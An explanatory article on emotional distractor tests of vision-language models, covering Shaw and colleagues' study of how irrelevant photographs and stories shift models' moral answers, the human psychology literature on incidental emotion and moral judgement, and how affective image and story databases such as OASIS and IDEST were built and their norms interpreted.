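# Emotional images and stories as distractors in tests of vision-language models

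## What is an emotional distractor test?

An emotional distractor test measures whether an irrelevant picture or story with a known emotional effect changes an AI model's answer to a question. In one trial, a model receives a photograph of garbage and must then answer A or B to choose between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring them. The photograph gives no information about how badly the victim is hurt or what helping would require.

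Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used trials like this one in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They chose 30 photographs and 30 short stories, each set with ten negative, ten neutral and ten positive items, and placed them before moral scenarios from an existing collection. They call these items "moral distractors", but "emotional distractors" is more exact because the items supply emotion that should not affect the moral judgment.

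A single trial can't show whether the garbage affected the answer, because a model might ignore the victim whatever picture came first. The experimenters therefore ask the same question with the garbage, with a positive photograph such as beautiful scenery, with a neutral one such as a wall (the neutral condition), and with no distractor (the baseline condition). If the answer changes from the baseline as much after the wall as after the garbage, any added picture would probably have had the same effect, and unpleasantness has little to do with it. If the changes differ, unpleasantness may play a part.

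A stable judge should give the same answer in all of these versions because the reasons for and against each action don't change. The victim needs help just as much after a picture of garbage as after a picture of a meadow. So if the answer changes, something other than those reasons changed it. The test measures whether a model's judgements are consistent, not whether they are good. A model that ignored the victim every time would be perfectly stable, and so would one that split evenly between A and B on every question.

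Shaw and colleagues found that negative stories lowered the probability of the rule-following action by about 30 percentage points in the most affected model, while negative photographs never lowered it by much more than one point.

### What goes into the model and what comes out

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its image encoder turns each image into lists of numbers, which the rest of the model processes alongside the tokens. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token and uses those probabilities to generate its answer. Text-only models can be given the same test with stories instead of images.

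Experimenters prefer the probabilities to the written answer because the probabilities reveal smaller changes. Suppose the answer for helping the victim has a probability of 0.95 in the baseline condition and 0.80 after the garbage distractor (these numbers are invented). Helping is the more likely answer both times, so someone who recorded only the letter would see no effect, even though the probability of the other answer rose from 0.05 to 0.20.

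A model can express the same choice in several spellings, such as "A" and "a", each with its own probability. The moral scenarios in the distractor study come from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of large language models (LLMs, the text-producing systems behind chatbots). To get the probability of an action, Scherrer and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the answers that mean the same thing. For models whose companies do not release token probabilities, they drew many answers to the same question and counted how often each action came up.

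### Valence, arousal and norms

Valence is how negative or positive a stimulus makes someone feel. Arousal is how strong or activating that feeling is, from calm to excited. Stimuli with similar valence can differ in arousal. A quiet lake and a winning goal are both pleasant, but the goal is likely to be more arousing. Similarly, a snarling dog is more arousing than a heap of garbage, though both are unpleasant. A distractor that experimenters call "negative" has low valence, but its arousal can be high or low.

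Norms are the average ratings that a sample of people gave each item in a database. Shaw and colleagues took their photographs from the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS), which has norms for 900 photographs from 822 raters, and their stories from the International Database of Emotional Short Texts (IDEST). A norm describes the sample as a whole, so it can be accurate even though someone who grew up beside a landfill may feel differently about a photograph of garbage. Because norms come from people's ratings, an experimenter cannot assume that a photograph has a comparable effect on a model.

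### Morally neutral and morally irrelevant

An emotional distractor test needs stimuli that are morally irrelevant, but they don't have to be morally neutral. A stimulus is morally neutral if it shows or tells nothing that people judge right or wrong. It is morally irrelevant to a question if it gives no reason that bears on that question. Unlike neutrality, irrelevance therefore depends on the question as well as the stimulus.

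A photograph of garbage may not be perfectly neutral, since some people will think of littering and disapprove, but it has no bearing on whether to help an injured stranger. The same photograph could be evidence if the question were whether to fine a restaurant for dumping its waste. A death in the family can be morally relevant even when nobody has done anything wrong, because bereavement can excuse a person from ordinary duties. Shaw and colleagues therefore excluded stories about such deaths, along with stories that carry a moral lesson.

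They also concede that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual" and that they cannot guarantee it for every purpose. Their image prompt shows how easily a distractor can become relevant. It puts the words "Later, you see the scene in the image" between the photograph and the scenario, which a reader could take to mean that the accident happened among the garbage. The picture would then be part of the case, though it is still hard to see how garbage at the roadside could justify leaving someone there.

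### Three uses of the same databases

Researchers use rated pictures in three ways when they study AI models: as a target, as a yardstick and as a distractor. Good performance in one use is weak evidence of good performance in the others.

When the norms are a target, the model is asked about the picture itself and scored on how well its ratings agree with the human averages. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, tested 16 vision-language models this way, using pictures from two established photograph databases, the International Affective Picture System (IAPS) and the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS), and from a newer library of AI-generated images. The models had to name the emotion that human raters had scored highest, and a smaller group of them also predicted how strongly an average person would feel each emotion. For these predictions, the researchers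 drew 50 ratings per picture, close to the usual number of human raters, to compare the spread of the ratings as well as the average.

Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, had 17 models rate all 900 OASIS photographs four times, once with no age in the instructions and once each from the viewpoint of a young, a middle-aged and an older adult. They checked whether the models' ratings changed with age on the same pictures and in the same direction as people's ratings. They treat the models' ratings as judgements made on instruction and do not imply that a model feels anything. Distractor tests call for the same caution, because a changed answer after an unpleasant picture does not prove that the model is in a bad mood.

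Researchers can also compare norms with a model's internal activity, without asking the model anything. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, ran the OASIS photographs through 180 vision networks that had not been trained on emotion. Many had learned only to recognise objects. For each layer of each network, the researchers recorded the numbers that each photograph produced and fitted a regression from those numbers to the average human rating. They predicted each photograph's rating using a regression fitted to all the others. Accurate predictions mean that the layer carries information about how the photographs make people feel, whether or not the network uses it.

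In *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments*, Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026) studied both the prediction and the arrangement of valence and arousal in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space of numbers so that matching pairs lie close together. CLIP is related to the vision-language models described above but does not answer questions in text. In one check, the researchers took a photograph of a room or street, found its five nearest neighbours in that space, and compared the neighbours' average valence with the photograph's own. They also compared the arrangement of their own photographs with that of the OASIS set.

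Some studies use only part of a rated photograph database as their standard, or use ratings of words instead. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) uses the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant OASIS photographs as fixed reference points for measuring bias inside image-and-text encoders. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted a direction in the internal activity of three vision-language models for each of six emotions, such as fear and happiness. They then tested whether the main differences among the six directions follow human valence and arousal ratings of emotion words.

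Finally, the same pictures can be used as distractors, shown before a question about something else. The experimenter uses human ratings to choose the pictures but not to score the model's answers. On the target task, a model should respond to the unpleasantness of the garbage much as people do, while in a distractor test that unpleasantness should not affect its answer about the hit-and-run victim. One model can do both, just as a nurse can find a smell revolting and still treat the patient properly.

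A model can also do well because its image encoder passes on almost nothing about the photograph. Its answers then stay the same because there is nothing to distract it. Target and yardstick studies therefore help readers interpret a distractor result, even though they measure something else.

Some research that sounds similar falls outside all three uses. For instance, *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models' moral choices in a text mode and an image mode. It varies the form of the input rather than adding a rated, unrelated picture to a fixed question.

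### Why not simply pick some unpleasant pictures?

With norms, an experimenter can select pictures by a rule that others can check. Shaw and colleagues first removed photographs of people and animals and other extreme images, then took the ten with the highest valence, the ten with the lowest and the ten closest to the median. Without norms, the only evidence that the pictures were nasty or neutral would be the experimenter's own reaction. A null result would then be hard to interpret, because the pictures might have been too mild. A positive result would raise the suspicion that someone had tried pictures until a few of them worked.

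Nowicki and colleagues give reasons to prefer psychologists' image sets to the large collections of emotional images from computer science, although the latter would solve part of this problem. Psychologists built their sets for controlled experiments, using standard procedures and, in IAPS and NAPS, roughly 30 to 60 raters per image. The computer-science collections are larger and more varied, but they often rely on web crawling, crowdsourcing or automatic labels, with fewer raters and less checking. Many also give only an emotion category, such as "sadness", without measuring how far the image is from neutral. Experimenters need that measurement to compare negative, neutral and positive distractors.

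Ratings of valence and arousal, however, don't measure whether people see anything right or wrong in a picture, so Shaw and colleagues had to check by hand that the pictures were morally irrelevant. That check relied on the research team's judgement, whereas the emotion ratings came from hundreds of people.

### Why moral questions?

The unrelated question could be about arithmetic, but researchers turned to moral questions because of how moral benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions about right and wrong, are usually used. Users give a model value statements, questionnaires or short scenarios and treat the answers as a description of the model's values. Scherrer and colleagues' MoralChoice survey, a typical source of such questions, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly preferable (a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate into them), and 680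 high-ambiguity ones, such as a terminally ill mother's request for help in ending her life.

Inferring a model's values from its answers requires an assumption that Shaw and colleagues spell out, that models have stable moral preferences across situations with similar moral features. A benchmark presents each scenario on its own, but in use a moral question may come after a page of complaints or with a photograph that the user happened to attach. If such material can change the answer, a developer who relies on the benchmark score for a counselling service is extrapolating from how the model responds to isolated scenarios.

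Models' answers can depend on how a question is phrased, so Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario in six forms, combining three templates with two orders of the actions, and averaged the results. All six forms contain only the scenario. A distractor test keeps the wording of the scenario the same and changes what comes before it.

A distractor test also avoids a difficulty with using human verdicts as the answer key. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements, which may not be enough for models that give moral advice or act on their own. A distractor test mainly compares a model's answers with the same model's answers under other conditions. It still relies partly on human judgement, because people labelled which action follows which moral rule, but researchers can see that a photograph of garbage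 changed the model's answer in the assisted-suicide case without deciding which answer is right.

Shaw and colleagues took the idea of using emotional material, rather than irrelevant facts or random text, from situationism in psychology. This is the view that people's moral conduct depends heavily on incidental features of their surroundings and less on character than we tend to think. Its supporters cite experiments in which people were more helpful near a pleasant smell and less helpful beside a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute both the experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

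## Do irrelevant emotions change people's moral judgements?

Irrelevant emotions probably change people's moral judgements only slightly, if at all. Early experiments reported large effects of smells, noise and mood, but bigger and more careful studies of disgust and temperature have mostly found small effects or none. Some experiments recorded whether people helped a stranger, while others asked people to judge someone's conduct, and an emotion could affect either helping or judgement without affecting the other.

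### Smells, noise and helping a stranger

In *The Sweet Smell of... Helping* (1997), Baron tested passers-by in a large shopping mall. An accomplice of the same sex as the passer-by dropped a pen or asked for change for a dollar, either near a pleasant smell such as baking cookies or away from one. People near the smell were significantly more likely to help, and they reported a better mood. In a second study, Baron varied whether people rated their mood before or after the chance to help. The order made no difference. People again helped more near pleasant smells, and there was some evidence that their better mood accounted for part of the increase.

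People near a bakery may differ from people elsewhere in the mall for reasons unrelated to smell. For example, they may be in less of a hurry. A reader of the blog First Nerve (2012) raised a similar worry about a later mall study by Nicolas Guéguen, and the reply quoted Baron, who had made "every effort" to match the places with and without a fragrance. Guéguen's study is poor support for Baron's, since First Nerve added a note in 2019 that it was among several Guéguen papers whose reliability had been questioned.

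The noise experiments are better controlled because the experimenters produced the noise themselves. Mathews and Canon (1975), in *Environmental Noise Level as a Determinant of Helping Behavior*, first had 52 men wait, one at a time, beside a confederate who got up and dropped his books and papers. The share of men who helped him was 72% in ordinary room noise (48 decibels), 67% at 65 decibels and 37% at 85 decibels. The downward trend was statistically significant, but the difference among the three groups fell just short of significance.

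The next experiment took place on a residential street, where 80 men walked past a confederate who spilled books from an overloaded box. A lawnmower without its muffler stood nearby, either running or silent. Half the time the confederate wore a cast on his whole right arm. With the mower silent, 16 of 20 men helped when he wore the cast and 4 of 20 when he did not. With the mower running, 3 of 20 helped when he wore the cast and 2 of 20 when he did not.

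The noise almost wiped out the effect of the cast, as Mathews and Canon had expected. They think loud noise narrows attention, so the men noticed less around them, including the signs that someone needed help. They also considered that the noise might have put people in a bad mood, but doubted this explanation because only one of the earlier studies comparing bad moods with ordinary ones had found a clear difference in helping. They didn't ask the men how they felt, so the experiment can't rule mood out. Still, the lawnmower experiment is only weak evidence that unpleasant feelings make people less kind. If a model overlooked part of a scenario after reading a long, unpleasant story, it would be more like these men than like someone in a bad mood.

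### What situationists conclude

Situationists use such experiments to argue that character explains less of our behaviour than we think. A running lawnmower cut the share of men who helped the confederate in the cast from 80% to 15%. We usually explain a kind act by saying that the person is kind, but a kind person should help whether or not a mower is running. Knowing whether the mower was on might predict what the next passer-by would do better than knowing how his friends describe him.

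Mathews and Canon saw each man once and knew nothing about his character, so their experiment doesn't compare the effect of noise with the effect of character. The men who stopped to help despite the noise may have been the kindest of the eighty. To find out, researchers would have to watch the same people in several situations. This is much easier with a language model, because researchers can repeat the same question after every distractor and start each trial with no memory of the earlier ones.

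Shaw and colleagues describe two common replies to situationism without taking a side. Some critics dispute the experiments, and others revise the idea of a character trait to allow for circumstances. For instance, kindness might be a disposition to help people whose need one has noticed. If Mathews and Canon are right about attention, a kind man could then fail to help someone wearing a cast because he hadn't noticed it.

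Another reply, which Shaw and colleagues take from the philosopher Micah Lott, is that virtue is a skill that takes years to develop. Most people never fully develop it, so we should expect noise and smells to sway them. This reply preserves the idea of virtue, but anyone who accepts it must also accept much of what situationists say about most people, because a skill that few people have won't help much in predicting how an ordinary passer-by will behave.

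### A comedy clip before a moral dilemma

*Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (Valdesolo and DeSteno, 2006) is closer to a distractor test than the dropped-books experiment, and it includes life-and-death choices like those in some moral benchmarks. Valdesolo and DeSteno showed 79 people five minutes of either comedy from *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a small Spanish village. Immediately afterwards, the participants judged a set of dilemmas that included the footbridge case, in which pushing a large man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people.

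In a study by Valdesolo and DeSteno, 10 of the 41 people who had watched a comedy clip said it was appropriate to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, compared with 3 of the 38 who had watched a documentary clip. The clips made no clear difference to answers to the standard trolley dilemma, which has the same numbers of lives at stake but doesn't involve pushing anyone. They suggest that the thought of pushing someone produces a flash of aversion, and that a good mood makes the aversion feel weaker.

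The result is fragile because the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if one fewer person in the comedy group had approved of pushing. Arousal, rather than valence, might also have caused the difference, since the comedy was probably more exciting than the documentary and Valdesolo and DeSteno checked only how pleasant people felt.

Shaw and colleagues predicted that positive distractors would make models more likely to follow the moral rules in their scenarios, which include "Do not kill". In the human experiment, the pleasant clip made people more willing to break that rule, so a model that behaved like these participants would contradict the prediction.

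### Disgust and harsher verdicts

Most experiments on irrelevant emotion and moral judgement use disgust. Anger usually comes with the thought that somebody has done wrong, but we can be disgusted by rotten food without blaming anyone. Researchers therefore have a better chance of separating the effect of a feeling from the effect of a moral opinion when they use disgust.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, test what they call the amplification hypothesis, that irrelevant disgust makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. In the earliest published experiment they describe, researchers hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, "take" or "often", and then had them judge stories that did or did not contain it. Later researchers induced disgust with a novelty fart spray, a filthy desk and a scene from the film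 *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They expressed each result as *d*, the difference between the average judgements of the disgusted and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of people's judgements). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A positive *d* means the disgusted group judged more harshly.

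| Experiments | Estimated *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published only | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished only | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Disgust from tastes or smells | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Disgust from things seen | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
| Disgust imagined, remembered or read about | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.17 |

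An effect of 0.11 accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. The correction to −0.01 is needed because small studies with weak or null results tend to go unpublished, which would leave the published small studies leaning towards large effects, as they did here. Landy and Goodwin used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing (ten, in this case) and adds them back. The method assumes that missing studies skewed the published results. But small studies might also have found larger effects because they used stronger forms of disgust, so −0.01 is less certain than the published 0.11.

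Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper bound because some ways of inducing disgust may also provoke moral disapproval. People who watch the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the addict, and people who have to sit at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter. Their harsher verdicts could then come from this earlier disapproval and not from disgust. Landy and Goodwin think photographs of rotting carcasses avoid the problem of disapproving of someone in the scene, because they show nobody doing anything, but participants may still object to an experimenter who shows them such pictures without warning.

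Some of their results do favour an effect. In 13 experiments on actions that aren't wrong, disgusted people judged the actions somewhat more harshly (*d* = 0.21), although the unpublished experiments alone showed no significant effect. Disgusting tastes and smells also had a larger effect than other ways of inducing disgust, but that estimate was based on only eight results, and the largest came from an experiment that other laboratories have since repeated.

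### Repeating the experiments

In the original experiment, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water, then asked them to rate how wrong it was to do things such as shoplift or eat one's dead dog. The bitter drink made the ratings much harsher than water did (*d* = 1.09) or the sweet drink did (*d* = 1.22). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people, reported in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020).

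Participants rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust on average, compared with 1.4 for water. This was a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether a stimulus has the property the experimenter intended. Yet their moral ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were similar across the drinks, averaging 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink.

A more detailed analysis did find significantly harsher judgements after the bitter drink than after water. But people who drank the pleasant fruit punch were just as harsh, so disgust can't easily explain the difference. Without the punch, Ghelfi and colleagues might have reported a small effect of disgust. The punch served as a control, as neutral and positive pictures do in a distractor test. People's ratings of the six acts agreed poorly with one another in the replication, which makes small effects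 harder to detect.

Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, repeated a Japanese experiment on 78 people that had found an effect of *d* = 0.88. They asked 498 people online to spend six minutes writing about either a disgusting experience or an ordinary day at home. The two groups' moral judgements were almost identical, but so were their ratings of how disgusted they felt. Participants gave those ratings after the moral questions, by which time any disgust may have faded. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to disgust people with a writing task than of how disgust affects moral judgement.

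Temperature experiments don't have this problem. Earlier researchers had reported that people wearing a scarf packed with ice were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Sudo, Nakashima and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Temperature in Moral Decision-Making*, put 82 students in rooms at 21, 24 or 27°C and asked them to judge 16 such dilemmas. As expected, students in the cool room found the sacrifice more acceptable, but the warm room had no effect.

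Sudo and colleagues could not replicate the cool effect when they tried objects of different temperatures against the skin, another moral task and different lengths of exposure. Body temperature measurements and participants' reports confirmed that the temperature manipulation had worked. Together, the four experiments strongly supported the view that temperature made no difference. That conclusion covers only mild temperatures, and cold is more a bodily sensation than an emotion. Still, one success followed by three failures is a good reason not to rely on a single striking experiment.

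### Being disgusted and being easily disgusted

Shaw and colleagues predicted that unpleasant distractors would make models more disapproving of other people's actions. They cite a 2011 paper by Smith and colleagues as evidence of a similar effect in humans, saying it found that exposure to disgusting things lowers approval of gay marriage. But Smith and colleagues' paper, *Disgust Sensitivity and the Neurophysiology of Left-Right Political Orientations*, is about a trait, a person's general tendency to react strongly to disgusting things. They measured people's bodily reactions to disgusting images and found that those who reacted more strongly were more likely to oppose gay marriage. They did not compare people who had seen the images with people who had not, so their study doesn't support the claim about exposure.

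Shaw and colleagues also list a 2014 paper by Adams, Stewart and Blanchar that would have been a better citation. According to its title, exposure to a disgusting smell reduced support for gay marriage. That is the right kind of experiment, though it belongs to the line of research in which Landy and Goodwin found a small average effect.

The evidence on disgust sensitivity as a trait is much stronger. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and harsh moral judgement. But this correlation doesn't show that a disgusting picture would change anyone's moral judgement. Landy and Goodwin point out that the influence could run the other way, since people who are strict about hygiene may notice more dog mess and so feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism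 could also explain both.

Disgust may not be uniquely linked to moral judgement. The four studies in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* found that people who are sensitive to other feelings also make harsher moral judgements, and that easily disgusted people are harsher about things unrelated to morality too. This may be because some people react strongly to everything.

### What would a human-like shift be?

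The largest shifts in the models were much bigger than the human effect, although Shaw and colleagues describe the models' shifts as "mirroring observed trends in human moral psychology". If people were evenly split on a question, a *d* of 0.11 would move roughly four in a hundred from one answer to the other. The most affected model dropped by 30 points, and the largest drops compared with a neutral story were still above 10 points. If the corrected human estimate of about zero is right, the most human-like model would not shift at all.

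The shifts might instead reflect what people write about moods. Stories are full of characters who behave badly after a bad day, and people often mention a bad day to excuse what they did. Shaw and colleagues suggest that such accounts may be common in models' training text. They also found that, after a story about a messy roommate, a model generated reasoning that the user might be "in a bad mood" and predicted what such a person would be likely to do. A model could learn the popular belief that bad moods make people behave badly even if that belief greatly exaggerates the truth. Published psychology would reinforce the belief, since studies that found an effect were more likely to be published.

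In Landy and Goodwin's analysis, disgust that people imagined or read about had almost no effect on their moral judgements, and disgusting sights had a slightly larger effect. In the models, by contrast, stories had a much larger effect than photographs. This too is what one would expect if the models were following the plot of a story, although it could also mean that little of the photographs' content reached the part of the model that chose the answer.

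Whatever the explanation, a model that ignores an injured stranger after reading about a foul smell has made a mistake, even if people would do the same. Comparing the model with people matters for explaining the shift, but the published experiments are a poor substitute for testing people on the same distractors and questions. Such a study would have to be large, since Landy and Goodwin calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.11 requires about 1,300 people in each group.

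## How were the image and story databases made, and what do their ratings mean?

Psychologists made the image databases by collecting or generating pictures and asking people to rate them. They made the story database, IDEST, by gathering short stories, mostly from volunteers, and asking other people to rate them. The resulting norms predict the average response of a large group of similar people well, but they predict one person's response much less well, especially for arousal.

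The table below includes the Library of AI-Generated Affective Images (LAI-GAI), the newest of the databases ("affective" means emotional).

| Database | Items | Who rated them | Ratings per item | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 1,195 photographs | US psychology students | about 100 | 1 to 9 |
| OASIS | 900 photographs | 822 US adults, online | about 100 for valence and 100 for arousal | 1 to 7 |
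| NAPS | 1,356 photographs | 204 people, 60% of them Polish | about 55 | 1 to 9 |
| LAI-GAI | 847 AI-generated images | 2,470 people from 58 countries | 70 planned | 1 to 7 |
| IDEST, in English | 250 stories | 573 native English speakers | 20 to 25 | 1 to 9 |

### Where the pictures came from

The University of Florida's Center for the Study of Emotion and Attention built IAPS so that laboratories could use the same pictures and compare their results. The Center introduced it in 1997, according to *A Systematic Review of International Affective Picture System IAPS around the World*, and added photographs in later versions.

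*Adaptation of the normative rating procedure for the International Affective Picture System* (Lemos, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes how students originally rated the pictures. They sat together in a room, looked at each picture on a projector screen and marked their feelings on a paper form, the Self-Assessment Manikin. The form has a row of five cartoon figures for valence, from frowning to smiling, and another for arousal, from sleepy to wide-eyed. People can also mark the gaps between figures, so each scale has nine points. Lemos and colleagues repeated the procedure with 247 Brazilian students, who used their own computers. Their ratings correlated strongly with the original norms, so the ratings don't seem to depend on the classroom setting.

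Fewer of the photographs have norms for particular emotions, such as fear and disgust. Nowicki and colleagues tested models on 692 IAPS photographs with such norms, each rated by 60 people.

The IAPS copyright agreement forbids researchers to put the photographs on websites, which rules out most online experiments. Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images* that the official IAPS page no longer exists, so the photographs may also be harder to obtain than they were.

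Kurdi, Lozano and Banaji (2016), in *Introducing the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS)*, wanted a set that researchers could use online. They searched Google Images for pictures that anyone may reuse and modify. Most of the 900 photographs they chose came from Wikipedia and Pixabay, a free photograph site, and the set is free to download. In 2015, raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, earned 75 cents for about 25 minutes' work. They were probably more varied than the IAPS students, although liberal, white, highly educated and well-paid people were overrepresented.

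Each OASIS rater saw 225 photographs and judged only their valence or only their arousal, so that one judgement could not influence the other. The arousal raters also read an example explaining that a picture of an athlete winning a gold medal and a picture of another athlete losing a race through injury could deserve the same arousal rating.

The OASIS instructions asked about the picture more than about the rater, describing positive images as ones that "represent things that make us happy". The IAPS instructions asked people how they felt. In a pilot study with 184 people, Kurdi and colleagues found no significant difference in average ratings between the two approaches. People might feel what a picture represents, or they might simply judge how nice the picture is when asked about their feelings, and ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations.

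The NAPS photographs are larger and more recent than many in IAPS. *Nencki Affective Picture System* (Riegel, Moslehi and colleagues, 2017) reports that the database's creators took some of them around the world between 2006 and 2012 and got the rest from a Polish newspaper group. They left out pictures with visible logos, famous places or objects specific to one culture. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* reports that each rater judged 362 pictures, rating valence, arousal and whether the picture made them want to approach or avoid what it showed. Behnke and colleagues list NAPS under a licence that waives copyright.

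### Generating pictures instead of finding them

To make LAI-GAI, Behnke and colleagues began with pictures from older databases that had produced strong reactions. They asked ChatGPT to describe each one and gave the descriptions to image generators such as Midjourney. This produced 310 pictures, and the team made another 136 from their own ideas. They sorted the pictures into 12 categories, including fear, disgust, joy and a neutral one, and later made versions of some for different cultures, sexes and ages. Researchers from the relevant regions checked the cultural versions, and the team corrected about a third of the first batch in response to their comments.

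In a direct comparison, people rated the intended emotion about as high for AI-generated pictures (4.75 out of 7 on average) as for pictures from existing databases (4.67). The AI-generated pictures evoked sadness and anger somewhat less strongly, probably because the generators' content filters blocked injuries and violence.

A picture's category is a less reliable guide to the emotion it evokes than its ratings are. The intended emotion received the highest average rating for only 64% of the AI-generated pictures and 54% of the older ones, so an experimenter who wants a sad picture should check that people rated it as sad.

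Unlike raters for the other databases, LAI-GAI raters used separate scales for positive and negative feelings, and for arousing and calming ones. Someone with mixed feelings about a photograph of a soldier's homecoming can therefore score it high on both the positive and negative scales. On a single scale from negative to positive, they might choose the middle and appear indifferent.

The raters came from 58 countries, but they are a poor sample of those countries' populations because they took part in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. The pictures and ratings are free to download, and Behnke's *Data Card* lists evaluating machine learning models among their suitable uses.

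None of these four databases has ratings of right and wrong, unlike SMID, which covers moral content as well as emotion.

### How the stories were made

*IDEST* (Kaakinen, Werlen and colleagues, 2022) started with 354 stories in Finnish, French, German, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Most of the writers were volunteers, some of whom had entered writing competitions in Germany and Switzerland. The researchers wrote a few stories themselves to balance the collection. Every story had a first-person narrator and a target length of about 1,000 characters, or a little under 200 English words. The researchers edited stories to fit where necessary.

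Native speakers rated the stories in the original languages. The team then translated them into English, trying to preserve the emotional tone, and dropped those that were too short, had no real narrative or made little sense in English, which left 250. Each of the 573 English speakers then read ten translations and rated how each one made them feel, using the Self-Assessment Manikin, and how easy it was to understand.

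The English speakers gave the lowest valence, 1.24 out of 9, to a story about sexual abuse and the highest, 7.88, to one about an unexpected pay rise. The most arousing subject was a snake bite, and the least arousing was cooking. There are fewer neutral stories than pleasant or unpleasant ones, which is unsurprising because most writers were asked for an emotional story. The whole database is free for academic research.

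A story can start well and end badly, so the researchers also recorded its emotional arc. Three readers matched each English version to one of several shapes, most of them taken from earlier research on the plots of fiction. In a "tragedy" things get steadily worse, in "rags-to-riches" they get steadily better, in "man-in-a-hole" they get worse and then recover, and in "Icarus" they get better and then worse. "Oedipus" and "Cinderella" have two turns, and some stories keep the same tone throughout. The researchers assigned a shape when at least two readers agreed on it. The database lists the 33 stories on which all three disagreed as having no clear arc.

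The valence ratings mostly followed the endings. Tragedies averaged 2.95, rags-to-riches stories 6.72, and man-in-a-hole stories 5.17, near the middle of the scale. A story with a mid-scale rating may therefore still describe serious trouble that ends well. An experimenter who needs a neutral distractor would do better to choose a story with a mid-scale rating and a constant tone.

### How to read a norm

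An average rating doesn't show how much people disagreed. In OASIS, a photograph of a rooftop has an average valence of 4.06 on the seven-point scale and a sexually explicit photograph has 4.84, both fairly close to the neutral point of 4. But the standard deviation is 0.34 for the rooftop, the lowest in the set, and 2.03 for the explicit photograph, the highest. Nearly everyone found the rooftop neutral, while the explicit photograph pleased some people and displeased others, so only the rooftop would make a good neutral distractor.

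A norm also has a margin of error. For a typical OASIS photograph, it is about 0.2 points for valence and 0.3 for arousal, given the number of raters and how much their ratings varied. Smaller differences between two photographs may be due to chance.

Researchers usually describe the quality of norms by their split-half reliability. Kurdi and colleagues randomly split their raters in half, averaged each half's ratings of every photograph and measured the correlation between the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship between the two sets, and 0 means no linear relationship. Over 1,000 random splits, the average correlation was .984 for valence and .929 for arousal.

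Individual raters agree less closely than these figures might suggest. Kurdi and colleagues found that two people's ratings correlated on average at only .57 for valence and .24 for arousal.

Both pairs of numbers are right, because averaging removes much of the disagreement. Each person's rating reflects partly a response they share with other people and partly a personal one, which may come from loving dogs, for example, or having been bitten by one. When researchers average many ratings, the personal parts largely cancel out and the shared part remains.

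We can put numbers on this. If two raters correlate at *r*, the shared part accounts for a fraction *r* of the variation in one person's ratings, and the personal part accounts for the remaining 1 − *r*. Averaging *K* people leaves the shared part as it was and divides the personal part by *K*. The shared fraction of the average is therefore:

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*) = *Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

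The second version is the Spearman–Brown formula, which also gives the correlation we should expect between the averages of two groups of *K* people. Each half of the OASIS raters had about 51 people per photograph. For arousal, the shared part is .24, and averaging shrinks the personal part from .76 to about .015, which gives a reliability of .24/.255, or .94. The same calculation for valence gives .99. The next table uses the OASIS correlations between individuals to show how reliability should grow with *K*.

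| People in the average | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .57 | .24 |
| 5 | .87 | .61 |
| 23 | .97 | .88 |
| 51 | .99 | .94 |

The predictions fit the stories surprisingly well, so people seem to agree about stories roughly as much as they agree about photographs, although Kaakinen and colleagues measured reliability slightly differently. Their English norms, with 20 to 25 raters per story, had reliabilities of .97 for valence and .87 for arousal. The original Turkish stories had only five raters each, and their reliabilities were .83 and .67.

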